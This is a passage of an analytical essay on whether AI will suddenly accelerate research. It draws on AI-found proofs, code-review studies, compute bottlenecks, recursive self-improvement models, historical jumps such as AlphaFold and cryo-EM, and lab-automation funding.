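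On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting many variables to true or false so that a long list of simple conditions are all met. The hypothesis is that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Hundreds of papers assume this to show that other problems have no fast solution. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found its proof on 16 October and that OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. Anthropic says its own model has also disproved the hypothesis.

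Three computer scientists, two of whom helped to formulate the hypothesis, are organising an independent review. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) shows that they had not finished by 7 November, three weeks after the one-day computer check. OpenAI announced a third kind of result on the same day, a proof that a theory underlying particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof from the public until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't yet check or use it.

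So in mathematics the next bottleneck was checking the proofs, and then understanding them. Checking may not remain a bottleneck. If a model can write a Millennium Prize proof in Lean in 17 hours, it can probably formalise most of the other manuscripts too, and OpenAI plans to add more Lean versions. People would then have to check only the formal statements.

How much the second bottleneck matters depends on what people want. If they want more proved theorems, understanding matters only if someone has to understand a theorem before building on it. A model could build on earlier Lean proofs before anyone had read them. The withdrawn manuscripts show why it would need Lean to do this safely, since one wrong sign brought down three papers. But if mathematicians want methods they can apply elsewhere, somebody has to extract the idea from the proof. This does happen. OpenAI's *Ten advances in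 mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's disproof of another Erdős conjecture in May had already inspired further work by August. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Russell Impagliazzo, one of the three reviewers, would rather a person had found the new proof and explained how they thought of it.

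Fast proofs may also make people less willing to share their ideas. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first. Researchers would have a reason to keep promising directions secret. That would slow the people in the field, and the models as well if they depend on new human ideas.

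### More code, but not as much more software

Programmers have used AI agents for longer, so there is better evidence on what happens next. They submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their accepted pull requests within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of the tools.

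| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer was 2.09 times as high as before, but some of that rise may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave only 1.14 and 1.18, and chance could explain the second figure. He and colleagues think those methods underestimate a gain that grows with practice. In their main month-by-month comparison, developers produced about 1.5 times as much after three months with the tools and twice as much after nine. The gain was much larger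 in newer code than in code from before 2022, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The company's total pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. The company handled this mostly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, so the company seems to have removed a bottleneck without an obvious loss of quality. But that measure misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. People may check even less elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular public projects, although some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

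A doubling of pull requests in ten months is a step change in coding activity, but not necessarily in software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law can explain a gap of this size. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, testing it and preparing it for users. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the release arrives 1.3 times as fast. The extra code may also be less useful than earlier code, or developers may be using it for small improvements that don't need a release. The missing downloads suggest that users' time is another limit, since faster coding doesn't give people more time to try new programs.

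### Chips as a laboratory

Computing power limits AI research much as laboratory capacity limits other fields. An AI researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works usually has to train a model with it. If a company has 1,000 chips for research and each test uses 100 of them for a week, it can run only ten tests a week, however many ideas its researchers have.

This laboratory is easier to speed up than one that works with living cells. Researchers can often shorten a test by using more chips for it, and AI can write more efficient code that lets the same chips run more tests. But more chips cost money, and the data centres that hold them take time to build.

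AI companies report that their models already do much of the other work. In June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic later reported, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

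Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. This is consistent with the other figures. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If Anthropic could also spend the time saved on the remaining tasks, with σ at 0.5, research would be 1.8 times as fast. The share of code that Claude writes is a poor guide to either figure, because writing code is just one part of the research.

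Claude's share has risen from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and if it reached 90%, the same simple calculation would allow a tenfold speed-up. The lack of a doubling so far is therefore weak evidence about the next two years. But AI probably takes over the easier tasks first, so the share may not keep rising at that pace.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and authors may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. Still, the study suggests that once agents can build and run an experiment, the next bottleneck is judging which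 experiments will answer the question and what their results mean.

Human attention is limited in these fields too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very active people may account for it. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from contributors classed as "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once.

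An agent's judgment affects how much research a company can do with its chips. If half of the agent's experiments are badly designed, the company wastes half of the chip time it gives the agent. An agent that chose experiments as well as the best researchers would get more out of the same chips, much as choosing conditions well reduces the number of tests a self-driving laboratory needs.

### Can thinking replace experiments on chips?

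If AI could supply a million excellent researchers tomorrow but the number of chips stayed the same, whether AI research would jump would depend on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. It could jump if σ were above 1, but if σ were close to zero, the researchers would mostly be waiting to use the chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their estimate was well above 1 when they counted all the computing power a company used for research, but close to zero when they counted how many experiments the company could run at the scale of the largest current models.

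The method works from prices. When computing gets cheaper compared with researchers, companies use more of it per researcher, and σ measures how strongly they respond:

σ = ln(change in computing per researcher) ÷ ln(change in a researcher's wage relative to the price of computing)

An invented example shows how the same company behavior can support both answers. Over a decade, wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computing, and companies use 100 times as much computing per researcher. Then σ = ln 100 ÷ ln 10 = 2, which means thinking and computing are easy to substitute for each other. But suppose the largest models have grown so much that a full-scale experiment now takes 1,000 times as much computing. Each researcher can then run only a tenth as many of these experiments, and each one costs 100 times as much relative to a wage. Counting full-scale experiments instead of computing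 gives σ = ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.01 = 0.5.

So the disagreement is about what counts as an experiment. If tests on small models reliably show what will work in large ones, researchers don't need full-scale runs, and the higher estimate is more relevant. The lower estimate is closer to the truth if many methods behave differently at scale. Both probably happen, depending on the method. Data from four companies over eleven years can't show how common each case is, especially since things other than prices also changed in those years.

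Historical data are only partial evidence on this question because they come from a time when people did almost all of the thinking. Very cheap AI researchers might find ways to learn from small experiments that no human team would have had time to look for. They might also run out of useful things to learn from small models and need more chips again.

### When each gain must produce a larger one

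Unlike mathematics and biology, AI research produces something that can do more AI research. A better model helps to build its successor, which helps to build the next one. Many forecasts of a sudden jump rest on this loop, but it doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Suppose that progress consists of repeated doublings of AI's ability to do research, and let each doubling need d times as much research work as the one before. Better AI also gets more work done per month, so let each doubling multiply the amount of research work done per month by g. Then

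time for the next doubling = (d ÷ g) × time for the last doubling

Progress speeds up only if g is larger than d. In each row below, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | d | g | Months for each of four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research and has enough chips | 1.4 | 2 | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 |
| The same, but ideas get harder to find faster | 2.7 | 2 | 12, 16, 22, 30 |
| Ideas as in the first row, but chips are scarce | 1.4 | 1.3 | 12, 13, 14, 15 |

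In the first row, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that infinitely many would fit into 40 months. Something else would run short before then, but the speed of research would still jump. In the second and third rows, AI also improves AI, but progress slows down. Scarce chips slow progress because doubling the amount of thinking then produces much less than twice as much research.

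The share of research that AI does matters for the same reason. If AI does 26% of the work and becomes twice as productive, total research work rises by at most 26%, so g is about 1.26. g would be higher if the better model also took over new tasks. A company could therefore see little acceleration for some time and then a lot, as AI takes over the remaining work and g rises past d.

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues find that these feedback loops are not yet strong enough, which agrees with Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling. However, g should rise as AI takes over more of the research.

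People at the AI companies expect that to happen soon. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI improving AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These forecasters have seen internal results that outsiders have not, but their companies benefit when investors believe them.

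Others expect slower progress. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in nearly all mainly non-physical occupations in 2050, assuming it does so this century. The institute says recent test results suggest its experts substantially underestimate AI progress.

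Clark could be right about 2028 without any jump in research speed, because a model that builds its successor alone might take as many months as people did. If the loop is strong enough, equal improvements will take less and less time even when a company adds no chips. Companies could check this by recording how long each improvement takes on a fixed amount of computing power and letting outsiders see the results.

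## Whether past breakthroughs in one stage made research jump

Individual stages of research became much cheaper before AI agents existed. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell almost a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, and in 2021 biologists gained hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures almost at once. Neither change was followed by a large increase in new drugs. However, a few fields have sped up suddenly.

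### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts ran the broadest search for sudden progress, measuring each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate. Its researchers collected candidates from their own ideas, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered a bounty. They found usable data for 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge length to deaths from syphilis. They usually extended each earlier trend as a straight line or as steady percentage growth.

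Twenty of the 38 trends contained jumps of more than ten years, 88 in total. Many of these trends were so short or noisy that a jump meant little. The researchers judged only 14 jumps to be both clearly off the trend and larger than a hundred years. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, including the construction of an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb.

Several of these events involved a threshold, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner, but aeroplanes couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so gradual improvement in aeroplanes led to a sudden jump in the record. Research could jump in the same way if laboratories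 become reliable enough to run unattended. Grace adds that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump from the first intercontinental missiles, so steadily falling failure rates in laboratories might also give some warning.

Jumps were most common in secondary features of products, such as the size of ships. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of the trend, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its trend. Deaths were already falling fast, and the older treatment worked about as well for patients who could tolerate it. This pattern makes a jump in cures seem less likely, because cures are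 the main goal of medical research.

Whether a breakthrough counts as a jump depends on the measure used and the curve assumed for earlier progress. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump in ship size shrinks to 11 or 13 years if one assumes that ship sizes were following an accelerating curve.

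On average, each trend had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years, which is about a 1% chance per decade. This rate is a poor guide to the next decade. It is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump. But it may be too low for modern technology, because some of the trends include many centuries of slow progress and most of the jumps came after 1800.

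The study mostly measured levels rather than rates, but it also found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a sudden advance is often the start of a period of faster progress.

### Cheap genomes and expensive drugs

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing since 2001, when one human genome cost about $95 million. By October 2007 the cost was about $7 million. Laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. By October 2008 a genome cost about $340,000, and by October 2011 it cost less than $8,000.

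The fall in sequencing costs from 2007 to 2011 was a smaller jump than it looks on a chart, because costs had already been falling by about a third each year. At that rate, the same fall would have taken almost 16 years instead of four, so sequencing was about 12 years ahead of its trend in 2011.

Drug development, by contrast, became less efficient. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling Moore backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. The number fell about 80-fold over 60 years, even though sequencing, chemical synthesis and the screening of molecules all became far cheaper.

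Eroom's law shows that large gains in several early stages can coincide with falling output per dollar at the end of the process. The better tools may still have helped, since the decline might have been steeper without them. Scannell and colleagues point out that a new drug has to improve on a growing stock of good older drugs, many of them now cheap, and that regulators have become more cautious.

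The decline stopped around 2010, and Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that approvals per dollar had begun to recover. Cheap sequencing can't explain the start of that recovery, because most drugs approved in the early 2010s had entered trials before 2007. It may have helped later by showing which genes are involved in a disease. Companies also moved towards rare diseases and cancers, where trials are often smaller. The improvement in drug development has been modest compared with the thousandfold fall in the cost of sequencing.

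Cheap sequencing made a larger difference when researchers needed the sequence itself. The search for new enzymes described in the first section was possible only because laboratories had already sequenced a vast amount of DNA. Cheap sequencing also exposed another bottleneck, which was working out the structures of proteins. A protein's sequence of amino acids follows directly from the DNA, but its function depends on the shape it folds into. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), public databases came to hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences, while experiments had revealed the structures of fewer than 0.1% of them.

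### What happened after AlphaFold

Determining one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since 1994, researchers have competed to predict structures by computer in a contest called CASP, which compares their predictions with unpublished experimental results. A prediction that scores 90 is considered as accurate as an experimental result. Until 2016, the winning teams' average scores rarely passed 40. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

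The winning score rose by an average of less than two points a year from 1994 to 2016, even assuming it started at zero. It then rose 50 points in four years, a gain that would have taken more than 25 years at the earlier rate. Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021, and a year later it had released more than 200 million. Biologists had solved about 130,000 different structures by experiment in half a century.

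Hill and Stein followed the effects through the later stages of research up to 2024.

| Stage | Change after AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|
| Predicting structures | Near-experimental accuracy at almost no cost |
| Solving structures by experiment | No visible change in the total |
| Basic research on proteins with no earlier structure | 16% to 25% more papers, relative to other proteins |
| Early drug tests on those proteins | No increase found |

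Experimenters had good reasons to continue. AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need to see its shape when bound to a particular molecule. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. They acknowledge that scientists may also keep doing the work they trained for even when it has become less useful.

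AlphaFold made part of the experiment easier. To turn X-ray measurements into a structure, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they could do this for fewer than half of the proteins that had no known relative, and that share then rose by 21 percentage points. But this is the last step, and researchers still had to produce the protein, purify it and grow it into crystals first. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes a large American programme in which fewer than 3% of the selected proteins led to a published structure.

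Hill and Stein measured the effect on basic research by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins for which AlphaFold supplied the first structure. Papers about the two groups followed similar trends before 2021. After that, papers about the second group increased relative to the first, and by 2024 they were 35% to 40% above the level expected from the earlier pattern. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar effect with different data. Among papers that use structural knowledge, the share about genes with no experimental structure was about 22% higher by 2025 than before AlphaFold2.

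These are large effects for a single tool, but part of the increase may come from researchers switching from one protein to another. Proteins with known structures made up only 8% of Hill and Stein's sample, but each had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the others. The newly predicted proteins therefore accounted for about half of all the papers. If none of the extra papers replaced work on other proteins, 16% to 25% more papers about the newly predicted proteins would have raised the total by roughly a tenth.

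To measure the effect on drug research, Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in finding a drug. They found no detectable increase in tests on proteins with newly predicted structures, but the data are noisy and companies keep many such tests private. Hill and Stein suspect that knowing a protein's structure isn't enough on its own, because biologists first have to learn what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. Research linking the newly predicted proteins to disease had risen by 60% or more by 2024, relative to the other proteins, so drug research may follow.

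### Do AlphaFold's users do more research?

Studies of the people who use AlphaFold give higher figures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than comparable structural biologists. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights this result and the finding that papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. But researchers who built on AlphaFold2 published only 2.5% more papers, and clinical articles cited their work as a whole no more often. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, received support from Google DeepMind and says it kept full control of the methodology.

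Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't establish causation, since more productive researchers may simply adopt new tools sooner. Even if AlphaFold caused the whole difference, that would be consistent with the flat total that Hill and Stein found. Sun and colleagues report that papers citing AlphaFold2 accounted for about a fifth of the new structures in 2024. If those papers' authors produced about 47% more structures than they otherwise would have, the field's total rose by only about 7%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

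Mohnen and Gans estimate that the number of experimental structures rose by 41% for proteins whose whole structure AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. They compare these with poorly predicted proteins, so some of the increase may come from laboratories shifting effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. All of the increase came from further work on proteins that already had a structure, and the number of proteins solved for the first time did not rise.

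Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has led structural biologists to turn to new kinds of protein, but neither of the two results below looks like a sudden burst of exploration. Sun and colleagues found that the share of work on new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. They compared the whole field with a projection of its earlier trend. Other events around 2021 could also have changed that trend, although papers that didn't cite AlphaFold showed no such change. Mohnen and Gans found that structures from new protein families became less common, but their comparison would miss any effect that was the same for all proteins.

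### Factories built around a steam engine

In the AlphaFold case, later stages took time to respond because they needed other kinds of knowledge, whereas with electrification people had to rebuild the workplace. Oettl summarises the economist Paul David's account in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a central shaft, and belts carried the power to machines on several floors. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts gained little. The large gains came 30 to 40 years after the technology arrived, when companies built single-storey factories with a motor for each machine and arranged the machines in the order of the work.

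Slow adoption explains part of that delay. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Owners had little reason to tear down factories that still worked.

AlphaFold spread far more quickly, reaching a fifth of new structures in about three years, because researchers could download the predictions for free and fit them into their existing work. Laboratory robots are more like electric motors. Putting them into a workplace built for people often requires workarounds, such as the fake finger that presses a start button at the A-Lab. A company that designs its laboratory for robots from the start can avoid some of these problems, as the builders of new factories did, but most research will go on in existing laboratories for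 years.

David's case is weaker evidence about how long the change will take. Factory owners had to discover the better layout by trial and error, whereas AI may help laboratories plan theirs. But AI can't do the construction itself, and universities would still need time to replace their buildings.

### Two fields that sped up

A new instrument also changed structural biology. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) combines images of many frozen copies of a protein into a three-dimensional map. Until the 2010s the maps were usually too blurred to show fine detail. Better detectors and software then made cryo-EM the preferred method for large protein complexes and for proteins in cell membranes, many of which are hard to crystallise.

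*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) compares how many new ideas followed cryo-EM and AlphaFold. The number peaked much higher after cryo-EM. Experts attributed the difference to cryo-EM having changed how experiments were done throughout structural biology, whereas AlphaFold at first mainly influenced computational specialists. AlphaFold did more to revive old topics, by supplying structures that researchers had been unable to solve even with cryo-EM.

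Cryo-EM had such a broad effect largely because it removed the need to grow crystals, the step at which many projects had failed. Speeding up a stage helps only the projects that reach it, but removing the stage lets researchers start projects that were previously hopeless. The map that cryo-EM produced also led directly to the structure researchers wanted. The instruments cost millions of dollars, though, so not every laboratory could switch at once. A count of new ideas doesn't show how much faster biologists answered their questions.

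Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, are a clearer example of a jump in research speed. The record for the highest such temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, according to AI Impacts. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin (about −243°C). In 1986 researchers found a superconductor near that limit in an unexpected class of materials, ceramics that contain copper and oxygen. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. AI Impacts puts the new rate at 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times the old one.

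The 1986 discovery showed researchers where to look. It did not make any stage of the work easier, but many laboratories could already make and test similar ceramics. A new record needed only one good sample, without patient follow-up or regulatory approval. Amodei expects AI to find similar overlooked opportunities in biology, where confirming each discovery would usually take longer. Even for superconductors, the jump was in the temperature record, and engineers needed many more years to turn the brittle ceramics into useful wires.

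People remember dramatic breakthroughs, and researchers study those that left good data, so we can't use these cases to estimate how likely a jump is. A different set could easily give a more hopeful or a gloomier picture. But these cases do show that making one stage almost free doesn't necessarily speed up everything after it, since neither sequencing nor AlphaFold has done so so far. That could change for AlphaFold, because Hill and Stein's data end three years after its release, when its effect on basic research was still growing. In every case, people also continued to do nearly all the other work, so none of them shows what would happen if the same technology sped up most of the stages at once.

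## Whether the remaining bottlenecks would fall together

AI and robots could eventually speed up most stages of research. Whether this causes a sudden jump in research speed depends largely on how close together the speedups come. In the 36-month biomedical project, making thinking 100 times faster and bench work 25 times faster would make the whole project ten times faster, but that gain could come suddenly or gradually.

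| Schedule | Rise in research speed |
|---|---|
| Both changes within one year | 10x in that year |
| Thinking over five years, then bench work over the next five | 24% a year, then 28% a year |
| Thinking within one year, then bench work over the next ten | 2.9x in the first year, then 13% a year |

On the second schedule, the fastest year brings about eight years' worth of growth at the old 3% rate, less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

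The third schedule may be the most realistic, because software spreads faster than equipment. A 2.9-fold rise equals about 36 years of the old trend, so faster thinking could cause a jump by itself, long before the robots arrive. But the first-year gain would be 2.2-fold if peer review, counted here as thinking, still took 17 weeks. It would be only 1.5-fold in a project with 12 months of thinking and 24 months at the bench.

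### What could spread quickly

A better AI model can reach every laboratory with compatible equipment on the day of its release, but a robot has to be built, delivered and installed for each one.

| Possible trigger | Bottleneck it would ease | Position in late 2026 | Likely next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better research agents | Reading, planning and analysis | Tasks of hours to days, often with human help | Laboratory time |
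| Common instrument interface | Connecting and programming machines | Early version in a few laboratories | Older machines, unreliable protocols |
| Automated checking | Review | Works for formal proofs, unreliable for whole papers | Repeating experiments |
| General-purpose robots | Manual work between machines | Mostly demonstrations | Supplies and waiting times |
| New cloud laboratories | Access to machines | First US public network funded | Trained staff, reagents and queues |

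The first three triggers are mainly software. Investors are already putting a lot of money into research agents. Inc. Russia reports that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 and that the company has raised $1.2 billion to automate the research cycle. Dean says its agents have completed more than 5,000 cycles of improving models and computing systems, and that by some measures his staff are at least ten times as productive as people at the team's previous employers.

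Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure, and it comes from machine learning. Discovery Loop plans to move into medicine and materials later, where its agents, like any others, would have to wait for laboratories.

### A driver for every instrument

Instruments from different makers usually can't exchange data or commands. According to R&D World, even connecting a camera to a microscope's stage used to require custom software. Linking ten instruments to one another this way could take up to 45 connections. With one shared standard, they would need only ten drivers, the programs that translate between a computer and a device.

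Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* describes an attempt at such a standard, which the company began with the Janelia biomedical research campus and opened to a first group of users in August 2026. Each driver accepts simple commands, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The instrument's owner adds, in ordinary language, facts that the agent couldn't learn from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this information to produce a file listing what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent reads the file and operates the device.

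An agent doesn't have to supervise every movement. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, watched through a camera how the beam moved, and tried again. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

Anthropic says the standard cuts the work of connecting equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. A project with two months of setup and four months of experiments would then go 1.5 times as fast. The next project on the same instruments would gain nothing, so the standard would help most in laboratories that often change their equipment.

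The early results come from Anthropic and its partners. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one kind of drug-dose experiment about three times faster than before, with an agent controlling machines attached to three incompatible computers. The quantum-computing company QuEra used an agent to develop a controller that returns a laser to its required frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. But an agent can't run a laboratory unattended if it misdiagnoses faults. At the drug company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors came from foam in protein samples and not from a software bug.

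This trigger could spread more abruptly than any of the others. One company is writing a driver for ScanImage, a program that runs microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories, so a single update could let agents use all of those microscopes. But the standard doesn't yet work with instruments that lack a programming interface, and Anthropic has not yet made it open source. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it wants to keep scientists from being tied to one vendor, but that depends on competing manufacturers adopting the standard.

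*Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, discusses earlier instrument standards, which did not make laboratories easy to connect. But an AI agent can now use the connection to run an experiment. Safety rules may also slow adoption in Europe, where the Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

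### Checking without a referee

Automated checking could also spread as software. It would help most where a computer can determine whether a result is right, as Lean does for proofs. In a laboratory, software can confirm that the instruments worked and that the analysis gives the same answer when repeated, but not that another laboratory would get the same data.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest paying for that confirmation. Part of the income from a discovery would stay locked until an independent laboratory had repeated the experiment. The laboratory would not know whose result it was testing, which would make it harder for the two sides to collude. This could make published results much more reliable, but each repetition would use machine time that could have gone to a new experiment.

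### Robots that can use any bench

Most laboratory robots are arms that move samples between fixed machines, while people restock supplies and do whatever else the arms can't. A general-purpose robot that could use equipment made for people would take over much of that work. It could also spread faster than today's automation, because laboratories wouldn't have to be rebuilt around it.

Ilke Arslan, who co-leads Argonne National Laboratory's work on autonomous discovery, says in an undated AZoM article that humanoid laboratory robots might be 10 to 15 years away. According to the article, Argonne's combination of AI and robots could speed up discovery by tens to hundreds of times, but does not yet work faster than a human scientist. Its main advantage so far is that it can keep working overnight.

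Public spending on laboratory robots is still at prototype scale. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) announces $30 million over three years for four robotics test sites at national laboratories, or about $2.5 million per site per year. The department's Office of Science had planned to fund two or three sites at $3 million to $5 million a year each. The sites are meant to develop methods that other laboratories can reuse, so even if they succeed, those laboratories will still need funding for robots.

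### Paying for more laboratories

The US National Science Foundation is funding capacity more directly. It has awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams that will build a network of cloud laboratories, and the Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation, is adding about $20 million. Scientists will be able to run their own programmed experiments remotely, in fields from biochemistry to metals and electronics.

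The programme has grown quickly. In 2025, NSF planned to spend up to $100 million on at most six awards, each worth up to $5 million a year. It is now paying for laboratories for 20 teams, at an average of $4.75 million a year each. This is some evidence that funders put more money into bottlenecks, which would shorten the delay between faster thinking and faster experiments. But 20 teams across about nine fields is only about two per field. Discovery Loop alone has raised three times as much as NSF is giving all 20 teams.

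The network is part of the Genesis Mission, a US government effort begun in November 2025 to use AI in science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies. This funding will probably keep growing, since FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after.

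The $5 billion in commitments covers datasets, computing and research grants as well as robots. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* says about $293 million was available in the first large round, in which universities lead 168 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. A further 12 projects share $159 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). One of them aims to cut the time needed to design specialised chips from months to minutes, which would leave manufacturing and testing as the bottleneck.

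Some of the money does go to automated experiments. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) lists 14 projects on robotics, automated laboratories and the control of large experiments. Ames National Laboratory describes a separate $34 million award for 12 projects that combine AI with autonomous laboratories to develop industrial catalysts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* describes a Genesis project to link such laboratories into a network that could send work to idle machines.

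The mission's official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research and development. Doing so in ten years would mean growth of about 7% a year, which is far faster than the 3% trend but still gradual.

Private companies are building laboratories too. Rock-Torcivia reports that Lila Sciences has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Radical AI raised $55 million in July 2025 and reportedly another $60 million later. Lila and Periodic Labs are building laboratories similar to Radical AI's. Lila is also working with a national laboratory on a Genesis project about how charge moves through semiconductors, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

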